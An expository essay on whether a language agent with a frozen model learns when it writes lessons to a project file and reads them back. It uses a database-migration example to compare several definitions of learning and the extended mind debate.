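# Does a language agent learn when it follows retrieved documents, and does the answer matter?

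## How a language agent keeps a behaviour in documents

A language agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a text, proposes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result as more text, and proposes the next action. Many agents also keep documents between jobs. After one job, the agent writes down something it found out, and at the start of a later job, the program adds that note to the model's input. The model then acts differently from before, although nothing inside it has changed. Some researchers call this learning from experience. Others call it pattern matching guided by retrieval, because a fixed model received a different text and responded to it as it would have at any other time. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two descriptions also suggest different guesses about what the agent will do when its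 notes do not quite fit a case.

### Weights, input text and store

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and produces its output by picking one fragment after another. Those probabilities depend on the input text and on the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most people who build agents leave the weights "frozen", as they were when the model came out, usually because changing them takes a great deal of data and computing (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Memento-Skills*). Often the builders can't change them at all. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that outsiders could reach models such as GPT-4 and Claude mainly through an interface that gives no access to the weights. When the weights are frozen, an agent can adapt only through changes to its input.

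In-context learning is the usual name for a change in a model's behaviour in response to examples or instructions in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, if someone lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, a capable model will very probably supply the French for the fourth without being told to translate. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Brown and colleagues' 2020 work on GPT-3. We can't conclude from the name that the model learns, since the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input, and a new session starts without them.

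The store holds everything that the agent system keeps outside the weights between sessions, and retrieval selects items from it and places them in the input text. The simplest way to retrieve is to load one whole file at the start of every session. With a larger store, the program has to select items. Commonly, it converts each item and the current task into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then takes the items whose lists are closest to the task's. Some programs also let the agent open files when it needs them.

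### From a failed run to a rule

In a constructed example, a coding agent works on the software of a web shop, which keeps its orders in a database. Whenever the programmers change the structure of the database, they write a migration script, a small program that updates an existing database to the new structure. On Monday someone asks the agent to add a discount field to the orders. The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests, which check automatically whether the software still works. Thirty of them fail because a column is missing from the database. The agent finds the migration script, runs it, and repeats the tests, which now pass. Before the session ends, it adds one line to the project file: "run the migration script before the tests".

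On Tuesday somebody else opens a new session to make an unrelated change. The program loads the project file, which puts the line in the input text, and the agent runs the migration script first. It does the same in every later session that loads the file.

*Memento-Skills* divides such a cycle into five steps: observe, read, act, feedback, write. On Monday the read step finds nothing useful, the action fails, the failed tests provide the feedback, and the write step adds the line. On Tuesday the read step finds that line. The system that Zhou, Guo and colleagues built has a more careful write step than the agent in the example. After a failure, a model uses the record of the run to identify the stored skill most responsible, and rewrites that skill's files. The system then generates a test case for the new version and restores the old one if the new one fails. The coding agent has no such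 check, so if it had misread the cause of Monday's failure, it would have written the wrong rule.

### The policy changes and the model does not

The same paper gives a formula for an agent of this kind. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

$$P(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} R(c \mid s, M) \times L(a \mid s, c)$$

Here *s* is the agent's situation, *a* is a possible action, and *M* is the store at that moment, made up of items *c*. *R* is the retrieval policy, the chance that the system picks item *c* in this situation. *L* is the chance that the frozen model takes action *a* given both the situation and the item as input. Multiplying the two chances for each item and adding the results gives the chance that the agent as a whole takes the action.

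Suppose, using invented numbers, that on Monday morning the store holds only a note about code formatting, and that with this note in its input the model runs the migration script first 10% of the time. The sum has one term, 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. By Tuesday the store also holds the migration rule. The system retrieves the rule with probability 0.9 and the formatting note with probability 0.1, and with the rule in its input the model runs the script first 95% of the time. The sum is now 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865.

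The agent now runs the script first nearly seven times in eight, up from one time in ten. The model's own terms have not changed. With the formatting note, it still runs the script first 10% of the time, and with the rule, it would have done so 95% of the time on Monday morning too. This is the basis for the argument that a frozen model does not learn. A project file that loads whole is an even simpler case. The file counts as one item with a retrieval probability of 1, and writing to the store replaces the old file with a longer one. In systems that retrieve several items together, *c* has to stand for the whole selection.

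Zhou, Guo and colleagues measured such a change in a system that used Gemini-3.1-Flash as its frozen model. They gave the system 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions written by experts, and let it retry them over several rounds while it revised its library of skills. The library grew from 5 skills to 235, and the success rate on those questions rose from 30.8% to 54.5%. Some of the rise may come simply from retrying the same questions with feedback. The result is evidence that a system's output can change a lot while its model stays the same, but it is weak evidence about performance on new questions.

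A system with a "frozen" language model may still train other components. *Memento* (2025), an earlier system in the same line, stores past cases and trains a separate function to estimate how useful each case will be, adjusting the function as new cases arrive. *Memento-Skills* trains a small embedding model in advance, on artificial queries, to select skills. In a trial on 140 queries, this model ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, against 54% for the same kind of model without the extra training and 32% for keyword matching. Both designs therefore include weights trained for retrieval, while the migration example has only a text file.

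The formula covers reading from the store. For writing, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a second equation:

$$M_{t+1} = T(M_t, e_t; \pi_t^{\mathrm{mem}})$$

The next state of the store depends on its present state, the latest experience *e*, and the system's rules for managing memory. The paper warns that a changed store is not in itself evidence of learning. The agent may never retrieve an item, may retrieve it but not use it properly, or may perform worse because of it. The retrieval formula implies the same, because an item with almost no chance of retrieval adds almost nothing to the sum, and an item that leaves the model's choice unchanged has no effect.

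### What agents store

The document closest to the original event is a raw record, a stored transcript of what the agent did and what happened next. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes this as the basic level of agent memory, where each run is stored as one entry containing a sequence of observations and actions. In the migration case, the raw record would be Monday's full transcript, including the failed tests.

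ExpeL, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2023, is an old system but still a clear example. In a training phase the agent attempted each task, wrote a reflection if it failed, tried again, and kept the transcripts. It then got one attempt at each new task, with its most similar successful transcripts in the input as examples. On ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, it completed 59% of the tasks, against 40% for an agent without the stored material. When the researchers chose the transcripts at random instead of by similarity, the figure fell to 42.5%, so most of the gain depended on retrieving similar ones. ExpeL also drew general insights from its transcripts. Transcripts alone did better than insights alone on ALFWorld (55% to 50%) but worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia (31% to 36%).

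Insights are short rules or summaries written from raw records. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made them the main unit of the store. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice, and the system extracts them from failures as well as successes. For a new task, it retrieves the nearest ones and adds them to the model's instructions. On WebArena, a collection of tasks on working websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 48.8% of cases with these insights, 42.1% with an older method that stores raw transcripts, and 40.5% with no memory. The system was not told whether it had succeeded. Another call to a language model judged that, so a wrong judgement could end up in the store as a lesson. The scores also do not show whether the agent acts on what the insights say, which would have to be tested by an experiment on their content.

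An agent can also store programs. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing code. The agent ran each program, read any error messages, and revised the program, for up to four rounds. If a second instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the agent saved the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of its description. It could then retrieve the program and build on it in later tasks.

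The researchers then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all twelve attempts with its library and in eleven without it. The library mainly saved effort, as the agent needed roughly 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task instead of 26 to 36. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent program, which succeeded in four of twelve attempts after failing all twelve on its own. This suggests that a good part of what Voyager had gained could be copied to an agent that had never had the experience.

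People also write instructions for agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI promotes an open format for the same purpose called AGENTS.md. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 software projects and found that 75.9% contained test procedures, more than any other kind of instruction they reported. An instruction to run a script before the tests would therefore be ordinary in such a file.

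It is often hard to tell who wrote a given line. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write CLAUDE.md and Claude keeps its own notes in a separate "auto memory", but a user can also ask Claude to add something to CLAUDE.md. The agent in the example must have had some permission of that kind. The reason for a line is usually missing too. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked the instructions in project files from 1,867 repositories and found a recorded reason for only 0.9% of them. The median file held 39 instructions, and files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes. If the web shop replaces its migration script, the rule may well stay in the file.

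The example is also simpler than practice because its agent always obeys. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. A project file can also change an agent's behaviour without helping. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports experiments with two coding agents on real software projects, in which a real AGENTS.md could alter what an agent did but never turned a near miss into a pass. Those files were general, and the study leaves open whether an agent would gain from a specific fact that it could not work out for itself. The migration rule falls between these cases. It is specific, but the agent did work it out after one failed run, so the line in the file saves the agent from repeating that failure.

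### What the migration rule leaves open

The rule began as a condensed lesson. It is stored as an instruction in a file meant for people to write, and the agent uses it as a procedure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* sorts stored items by how the agent uses them, so the same sentence can count as a fact in one session and an instruction in another. That is a sensible way to organise a store, but it does not help much with the puzzle of Tuesday's session. The session would have gone exactly the same way if a programmer had typed the identical line on Monday evening.

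The model's weights haven't changed, but the agent together with its file does something new because of something that went wrong on Monday. That is much of what people ordinarily mean by "learning".

It is also unclear how one could find out. Somebody would have to remove or change the line, or give the agent a project where the database needs a different step first. Watching the agent run the script on Tuesday is not enough, because it might have run it anyway, as it did one time in ten with the invented numbers above.

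If the agent has learned something general about tests and databases, the team might give it the next project with fewer worries. If it is only following the line in its documents, they should expect Monday's failure again wherever that line is missing or out of date. A company that approved the agent in January because its model was frozen also has to decide whether that approval still holds in December, after a year of additions to its documents.

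## Choosing a definition of learning

Whether the agent in the migration example learned anything depends first on the definition of learning. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed definitions that lead to different answers in this case. To compare them, we will assume that the learner, if there is one, is the model together with its project file, though whether to judge that combination is a separate question. We will also assume that every session starts from an old copy of the shop's database, so the tests fail until somebody runs the migration script.

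### Improvement at a task

Many computer scientists define learning by its results. In *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, defined it as "changes in the system that are adaptive", meaning that they let the system do the same task, or others from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". According to Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, most machine-learning researchers once accepted this definition.

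Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook gives a more exact definition, which Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces. A program learns from an experience E if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. Course slides from the University of Washington also quote Mitchell as saying that a learning problem is well defined once E, T and P are fully specified.

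For the migration example, let E be Monday's session, T all later changes to the shop's code, and P the share of sessions in which the agent runs the script before the tests. With the invented figures used earlier, P rises from 10% to 86.5%, so the agent has learned. Now let P be the share of jobs that the agent eventually finishes. The agent finished Monday's job without the rule, after one failed run, and would presumably have finished Tuesday's the same way, so P has not improved. If T covers the team's other projects, where the file does not load, the agent performs as it did before.

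This sensitivity is useful because people who claim that an agent has learned may mean anything from one saved test run to a new competence, and under Mitchell's formula they have to say which.

Improvement is a poor guide to what people ordinarily call learning, as Scott (1983) argued against Simon in *Learning*. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better next time without having learned anything. When Scott told his readers which day of the week he was born on, they learned something, although it is hard to think of a task they would do better as a result. He also pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which got worse against strong opponents after learning from weak ones.

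The razor blade comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks the migration agent learned. If a programmer adds the line to the project file on Monday evening, the agent does better on Tuesday because somebody has fitted it with a better part. Simon's definition counts this as learning, since the system has changed and works more efficiently. Mitchell's doesn't, unless the edit counts as part of the agent's experience. Simon seems to have known that his definition was too loose, because Dietterich reports that he called it "only partially satisfactory".

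### A change in behaviour with a cause in the environment

Some psychologists define learning functionally, as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. The change need not be an improvement, so a child who becomes afraid of all dogs after one bite has learned, even if the fear does the child no good. A regularity can be a repeated event, two events that occur together, or an action and its outcome, and one occurrence of such a pair is enough. A single stimulus at a single moment is not a regularity, so a person who jumps at a loud bang has not learned anything by jumping.

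Monday's session contained a regularity of this kind. The tests failed when the agent ran them without the script, then passed when it ran them after the script had run. This regularity changed the agent's behaviour on Tuesday, so the agent learned.

Jan De Houwer and his co-author Hughes apply such a definition to machines, genes and groups as well as organisms. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explained why he ignores how a system stores what it has learned. Different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so a definition tied to storage makes them very hard to compare. If he is right, whether the agent has learned does not depend on whether the change is stored in a text file or, as in an animal, in a nervous system.

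The claim about the cause still needs evidence. A baby's grip reflex disappears with age, but that is learning only if something in the baby's environment caused it, and the cause might instead be normal brain growth. An agent's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to its experience. If the provider had released a new version of the model on Monday night, that alone might have made the agent run the script first on Tuesday. With software, an experimenter can check by repeating Monday's session with a database that is already up to date. Nothing fails in that session, so the agent should have no reason to write the rule. If it still runs the script first on Tuesday, the failed tests were not the cause.

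The weakness of the functional definition is that knowing an agent meets it predicts so little. It shows that Monday's events changed what the agent does, but not whether the agent will cope with a different database in a different project.

### A change that lasts when the help is gone

Researchers who study teaching worry about the opposite, that people who do well during a lesson may not have learned much. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) describe learning as relatively permanent changes in comprehension, understanding and skills that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what a teacher can measure during the lesson. An observer can see performance but has to infer learning (Bjork, 1999). Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge or a skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it wherever it is relevant,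 including in situations unlike the training.

A student who solves ten equations with a worked solution beside her has performed well, but she may not have learned how to solve them. To find out what she has learned, her teacher takes the solution away, waits a week and sets different equations. *Learning versus performance* also cites early research on animals and motor skills that found learning had occurred when performance had not visibly changed.

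Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, make a related distinction for machines. They ask whether a language model can be anxious or depressed in any sense that would help psychiatry, but their test also works for other changes. The experimenter opens a new conversation with nothing carried over from the old one. If the change disappears, it depended on the text in the model's input, and the model itself is the same as before. If the change persists, it is in the weights. They treat a memory file as text that the system reads, so the new conversation begins without it.

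The migration agent loses its new habit under that test. Without the project file, the model runs the script first about one time in ten, as it did on Monday morning. Ng (2025) concludes more generally in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that a language model with fixed parameters and purely deterministic computation is "clearly incapable of learning", because it cannot update its internal state. This argument does not cover an agent that can write to a file and read it back, because such an agent has a state it can update.

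If the file counts as part of the learner, the agent easily meets the retention requirement, because the line will stay there until somebody deletes it. But the agent hasn't shown that it can apply what it kept more widely. The rule is to run one script in one project, which doesn't help in a project where the tests need a running mail server. The model's training may have covered mail servers, but that knowledge would not have come from Monday's failure.

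This definition is useful because it keeps observers from mistaking good support for competence. But internal change in an organism is hard to detect, which is one reason functional psychologists avoid such definitions. With a frozen model, by contrast, we know before any session that the weights will not change, so defining learning as a change in the weights settles the question without looking at what the agent does.

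### A rule that holds for new cases

Mathematicians who study learning ask how well a rule drawn from some cases will work on others. The best-known standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. In symbols:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{error}(h) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here *h* is the rule the learner settles on after seeing a random sample of cases. Its error is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on a new case from the same source. The number *ε* is the largest error we will accept, and *δ* is the largest chance we will accept that the sample leads to a worse rule. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, at least 95% of samples must lead to a rule that is wrong on at most 10% of new cases. Dietterich points out that proofs of this kind need assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on how complicated the correct rule can be.

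The standard applies to a procedure for making rules, so a single rule cannot meet it or fail it. Monday also supplied only one case, and nobody chose it at random. Suppose the migration rule is wrong for one session in five, because those sessions concern parts of the shop that don't use the database and running the script wastes time. A randomly chosen session would agree with the rule 80% of the time, so a single success is very weak evidence for the rule. Fourteen independent sessions would all agree with it only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so a record like that would be fair evidence that the rule is wrong less often than we supposed. This arithmetic assumes that the rule was fixed in advance. A learner that picks its rule from many candidates needs more cases, since one of the candidates may fit by luck.

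Dietterich uses ID3, a 1980s program that learns to sort objects into classes, to show how far a program can generalize from a single case. After seeing one small red square labeled "pretty", ID3 classifies every object as pretty. After then seeing a large black square labeled "ugly", it forms the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, although size would have separated the two squares just as well.

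The coding agent made a similar leap when it turned one failed test run into a rule for every session. Its rule is probably a much better guess than ID3's, because the model's training included a lot of text about databases. But that means much of the generalisation comes from that training, and Monday's session only prompted it.

By this standard, the agent has not yet shown that it learns. To show this, someone would have to collect many rules the agent wrote after many failures and count how often they hold in new sessions. A line typed by a programmer would not be evidence, because the agent did not infer it from a sample. The guarantee also lapses if the shop replaces its migration script, because later sessions no longer come from the same source as earlier ones.

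Of these definitions, only PAC learning includes an error rate, which is valuable to anyone who has to rely on the agent. But it leaves out single facts. Someone who finds out a colleague's telephone number has learned it, even though there are no new cases to test that knowledge on.

### Something the agent could not have worked out

Dietterich's own definition is easiest to apply to single facts. He first proposed it in "Learning at the Knowledge Level" (1986) and later revised the argument because he thought it was imprecise. He built on Allen Newell's idea that an observer can describe a system by its goals and knowledge, without looking inside. The observer watches what the system does and credits it with whatever knowledge would make that behaviour rational. Dietterich added the idealisation that the system has unlimited time to compute before it acts. The system has learned at the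 knowledge level if the observer's description of its knowledge, under that assumption, changes over time.

Dietterich distinguishes gaining knowledge from getting faster. One program in his chapter determines whether one object can be safely stacked on another. It starts with a theory from which it can prove the answer for any pair, but slowly. From examples, it derives a shortcut that compares the two objects' volume times density. The program then answers faster, but it has gained no knowledge, because with enough time it could already have answered every question. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning.

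Dietterich's contrasting case is Prolog, a programming language that answers questions from stored facts and rules. A user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. Asked whether Homer is mortal, Prolog answers "no", which he takes to mean that it does not know. The user then enters that Homer is a man, and the answer becomes "yes". "It has learned something new", Dietterich writes. Prolog could not have computed that answer from the earlier facts.

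Before Monday, the coding agent was in a similar position. The model had a lot of general knowledge about migration scripts, which is presumably why it sometimes ran one first without a rule. But the agent could not have deduced from that knowledge that this shop's tests start from an old database. The failed run supplied that fact, so the agent learned at the knowledge level.

The verdict changes if the program puts the shop's whole code, including the script and the test settings, into the input at the start of every session. A model with unlimited time could then work out that the script has to run first. The line in the file would only make the agent faster, like the shortcut for stacking objects.

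That difference is real, and someone who knows the project can usually tell which case applies. But the definition is hard to apply exactly, because nobody can give a real program unlimited time. The observer has to estimate what the program would have worked out, and Newell himself called such descriptions "radically approximate". The definition is also very easy to satisfy. Dietterich accepts that any simple memory unit qualifies if it is treated as a system by itself, because its output depends on earlier input. The text file would then have learned the migration rule even if no model ever read it.

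### Being told and finding out

Prolog learns about Homer because a user tells it. An older chapter on AI, also titled *Learning*, lists being given information as one of the basic ways to learn, alongside having innate or built-in abilities. People learn most of what they know about history and geography by being told. So the agent may have learned the migration rule even though a programmer wrote it.

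Scott instead says that a system learns when it stores its interactions with its environment as a "retrievable representation", one that the system itself can find and interpret. Facts that the designer supplies are also knowledge, but the system did not learn them. Under this definition, the agent that wrote its own line on Monday did learn, because the line came from its interaction with the database and the agent could use it later. If a programmer adds the line between sessions, the agent has not learned, because the line does not represent any interaction the agent had.

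However, it matters less who wrote the information than whether it reached the store through something that happened to the agent. Scott's readers learned his weekday of birth because he told them. Similarly, if the programmer tells the agent during a session to run the script first, and the agent saves that instruction, being told is part of the agent's experience, so Scott's definition should cover it.

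Schulz and Scheuber distinguish two ways a machine can enter a new state. The change comes about by consequences when it follows from the outcomes of the machine's own actions, such as a tool failing. It comes about by description when the input names or shows the new state. The migration agent went through both kinds of change, by consequences on Monday, after it ran the tests too early, and by description on Tuesday, when it read what to do.

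How people acquire a response can affect when they show it. Schulz and Scheuber report an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face. Some participants received a shock after seeing the face, others watched somebody else receive one, and a third group was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups showed the same fear response, measured by the skin's electrical conductance. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told no longer responded, but the other two still did.

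Nothing like that can happen on Tuesday in the migration example, because the model reads the same text whoever typed the line. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour who wrote it, even over many sessions. The line's history could make a difference only if the store kept more of it. If the input included the record of Monday's failure, the agent might see that the rule was about a missing column and leave the script alone when no column was missing. Chakrabarti's count of recorded reasons showed that project files rarely include that much.

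Who wrote the line does matter for a different forecast, how the agent will develop. An agent that drew a correct rule from one failure may well do the same after the next, so a line it wrote is some evidence about its development. If a programmer wrote the line, it is evidence about the programmer instead, and the file may stop improving if he leaves the company.

An agent that reads the same instruction every morning may still not have learned it. When a person has learned an instruction, usually nobody needs to repeat it. A new employee might start by following a checklist on the wall, but after a few weeks she has learned the routine and could work without it. The migration agent never gets to that stage. It follows the line on Wednesday because it reads it that day, and after a hundred such sessions the model would depend on the line as much as before.

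One can fairly object that the employee also retrieves the routine from a store, her memory. But this supports only the narrower claim that the agent learns when it saves a document, not when it follows one. Scott associates learning with storing information rather than retrieving it. If the agent in the example learned, it did so on Monday, when it drew a rule from a failure and saved it, and on Tuesday it used that rule.

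### When agents write that they have learned

Agents also write a good deal about their own learning. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment. They collected posts over twelve days in January and February 2026 and kept 28,683 after removing automated spam. Many read like tutorials, reports of discoveries or advice on other agents' problems.

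Chen and colleagues separate three levels to avoid reading too much into this. At the level of discourse, what agents write has the form of an exchange between learners. Operational adaptation means that an agent changes its behaviour because of an interaction, for instance by saving information to its persistent memory. Cognitive learning involves genuine understanding or acquiring a skill. Chen and colleagues mainly study discourse. They offer some evidence of operational adaptation, since agents refer to earlier posts in the community, but make no claim about cognitive learning.

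The comments show the gap between the levels. Two researchers classified 138 comments from five discussion threads and put 12% (about 17) in a category for applying what another agent had shared. Their example is "Saving this to my local learnings". An agent can write that without saving anything, and even if it saves the post, it may never retrieve it. Chen and colleagues also estimate that people were partly steering 15–20% of the active posters, so some apparent lessons may have come from a human operator.

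The migration agent clearly shows operational adaptation, because it saved a line and later acted on it. That would be true even if it had never called the line a lesson. Cognitive learning is harder to judge, partly because the category includes either understanding or skill. Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent built up a library of working programs, and it would be reasonable to call that acquiring skills. Showing that it understood anything about Minecraft would require different evidence. The term "operational adaptation" is useful for reporting what an agent did without deciding whether it learned.

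The table gives verdicts for the model together with its project file, except where it mentions the model alone. It includes Scott's definition because the verdict under that definition can depend on who wrote the line.

| Definition of learning | The agent wrote the line after its failure | A programmer typed the same line between sessions | Fact on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement at a task | Yes, for running the script first in this shop; no, for finishing jobs or for other projects | Yes if any helpful change will do; doubtful if the improvement has to come from experience | Which tasks and which measure of success the speaker has in mind |
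| Change in behaviour due to regularities in the environment | Yes | Yes, if learning by instruction counts | Whether the failed tests, or the programmer's words, caused the change |
| Lasting internal change | No for the model alone; with the file, retention but little transfer | The same | Whether the behaviour survives without the text, and whether it extends to other situations |
| Generalisation from a sample (PAC) | Not shown by one case | No, as the agent saw no sample | How often the rules that the agent writes hold in new sessions |
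| New knowledge (knowledge level) | Yes, unless the rule already followed from what the agent had | The same | Whether the agent could have worked out the rule without a further observation |
| Retrievable representation of past interactions | Yes | No | Whether the line came from something that happened to the agent |

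## Deciding whether the model or the whole system is being judged

So far we have treated the learner as the model together with its project file. If we judge the model alone, it has not learned, because without the rule it runs the migration script first no more often on any later day than it did on Monday morning. Two people can agree on this and still disagree about whether the agent learned, because one uses "agent" to mean the model and the other uses it to mean the model with its project file.

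The boundary can fall in other places too. Suppose that on Monday, instead of writing in the project file, the agent had changed the project's test command so that it always runs the migration script first. Tuesday's tests would pass even though no model had read the lesson. *Where It Lives Is Not What It Is*, a position paper on software design, uses a similar case to argue that knowing where a system keeps a lesson tells us too little about it. The same repository can hold advice that the model may ignore and a script that enforces it. With the changed test command, it would be odd to say that the model learned anything, but the shop's software has kept something from Monday.

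### The argument from frozen weights

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue for looking at the model. They divide the ways of changing a language agent's output into two. One can change its adaptive state, meaning the weights or some other trained component, or one can change the text that the model reads. Saving notes to a store changes only the text. In their notation:

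$$\theta_t = \theta_0$$

Here *θ₀* and *θₜ* are the adaptive states at the start and at session *t*. An agent may save thousands of reflections on its mistakes, but the model that reads them next time will be unchanged.

Xu and colleagues compare this with keeping a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps the writer only if she consults the diary and the situation is similar enough to remind her of the entry, whereas a lesson she has absorbed is available everywhere. They call the contents of a store a "memo" and reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the adaptive state.

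Almost by definition, an agent with fixed weights can do no more without its notes in December than it could in January. The conclusion that it has not learned also depends on the stricter definition of learning, as a change that lasts when the help is gone, and that definition is debatable.

Xu and colleagues support that premise with research on expertise. They cite Chi and colleagues (1981), who found that beginners in physics group problems by how they look, such as all those with inclined planes, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy. On this view, people become experts by reorganising what they know rather than by collecting more examples. But a note can state a principle as easily as an example, and Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can follow an abstract rule in its input, or even infer one. They insist only that the model loses this ability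 when the text is removed.

Xu and colleagues also concede that an agent with a store may improve substantially, and that builders can inspect a store and undo changes to it. They think releasing agents with stores was the right choice, and they often prefer a store for information that changes or that somebody may need to delete. They acknowledge that their theorem about new combinations of known concepts does not apply if the model already does well enough from its input, and that they have not compared both methods on leading models using the same amount of computing.

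The paper's conclusion is much bolder than this, describing agentic memory as "a lookup table, not a function" and claiming that agents with stores never develop expertise. A lookup table can only return what somebody put in it, whereas the body of the paper accepts that an agent can apply a stored rule to a case outside the store. The more careful version, that notes help the agent that has them without changing the model, is easier to defend and claims less than the title suggests.

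Under that version, a system with a frozen language model may also still learn. Xu and colleagues class a retrieval policy trained from experience as an adaptive learning channel. By that rule, *Memento* learns something because it trains its function for choosing cases, even though its language model never changes.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, use "learning" more broadly. They count in-context learning as a learning mechanism, and say that an agent which stores experience and retrieves it later can improve without any change to its core model. But they also say that performance suffers as the input grows longer, and that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its surroundings. They therefore propose using the store for fast adaptation and occasionally training the core model on what has accumulated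 there. Xu and colleagues recommend almost the same design, although the two groups disagree about what to call the store's contribution.

### Otto's notebook

The unassisted test looks fair if the store is a tool the agent uses. If the store is part of the agent, taking it away is more like removing part of a person's brain and then concluding that the person has forgotten things. Philosophers have argued for nearly thirty years over whether something outside the head can be part of a mind.

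*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he looked it up. They write that the information in his notebook "functions just like the information constituting an ordinary non-occurrent belief" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*). A non-occurrent belief is one that a person holds while not thinking about it.

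The philosopher Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that a device such as a calculator may be part of a person's thinking if that person always carries it and constantly uses it. The second, which she finds more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Agents raise both issues. The programs that Voyager saved while playing Minecraft are like the calculator, and the migration rule is like Otto's address.

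Clark and Chalmers did not want every book a person owns to count as part of his memory, so they pointed to four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily. He accepts what he reads there automatically. And each entry is there because he consciously accepted it earlier. They were unsure whether this last feature was necessary.

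The migration agent does better than Otto on constant availability. Otto has to take out his notebook, while the program loads the project file at the start of every session, whatever the model does. But this holds only inside the one project. A large store that the program searches is less reliable. With the invented retrieval probability of 0.9, one session in ten runs without the rule. That need not disqualify the store, since Inga must sometimes forget things too.

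Stores differ most in ease of access. A line already in the input needs no further search, but an item in a large store is useful only if the search finds it. Even the trained selector in *Memento-Skills* put a wrong skill first for 40% of the test queries. Otto would not trust his notebook if he turned to the wrong page that often. In the short story in Philosophy Now, he gets a laptop with a search program when his notebook is full, which makes him more like this sort of agent.

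It is uncertain whether the model accepts each line automatically, because it also reads the user's request and the code, either of which may conflict with the line. The model's ability to overrule the line is useful if the line is out of date, but it makes the line more like a colleague's advice than a memory. Still, people overrule their memories too, and a model that follows the rule 95% of the time, as in the invented figures, comes close to accepting it automatically.

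Whether a line meets the condition of past acceptance depends on who wrote it. The agent saved the migration rule after seeing the tests pass, which is probably the closest equivalent to Otto's earlier acceptance that we can describe without assuming the agent is conscious. A line that a programmer typed between sessions has no such history. If the condition is necessary, one line of a file can be part of the agent's memory while the next is not, even though the model processes both the same way. This awkward result is a reason to share Clark and Chalmers' doubts about the condition.

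So a short project file does about as well as Otto's notebook, and a large searched store does worse. If we accept the argument about Otto, the model with its file had the information on Tuesday before anyone asked for a change to the code. It had the information because of Monday's failure, so little more argument is needed to say that it learned it. Skills need more argument, because Otto could copy out the fingering for a piano piece and still be unable to play it. The migration rule avoids this problem only because the model could already run a script.

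### Objections to counting the store

One objection from Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, is that its supporters commit the "coupling-constitution fallacy". In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa describes arguments that start from the claim that something outside the brain influences thinking and conclude that it is part of the thinking. Clark (2006) repeats their joke that the pencil thinks that 2+2=4 because it is coupled to the mathematician.

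The warning applies to the migration agent. The project file affects what the agent does, but so did the out-of-date database on Monday, and nobody would call the database part of the learner. Anyone who counts the file as part of the learner needs a further reason.

Clark replies that the pencil is the wrong thing to ask about. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, however well connected it is to the monkey. A part can belong to a thinking system without thinking itself, so what matters is the job it does there. Likewise, the model with its file can have learned even if the file itself has not. This seems right, but we still have to decide which jobs count, and the four features of Otto's notebook are one attempt to do that.

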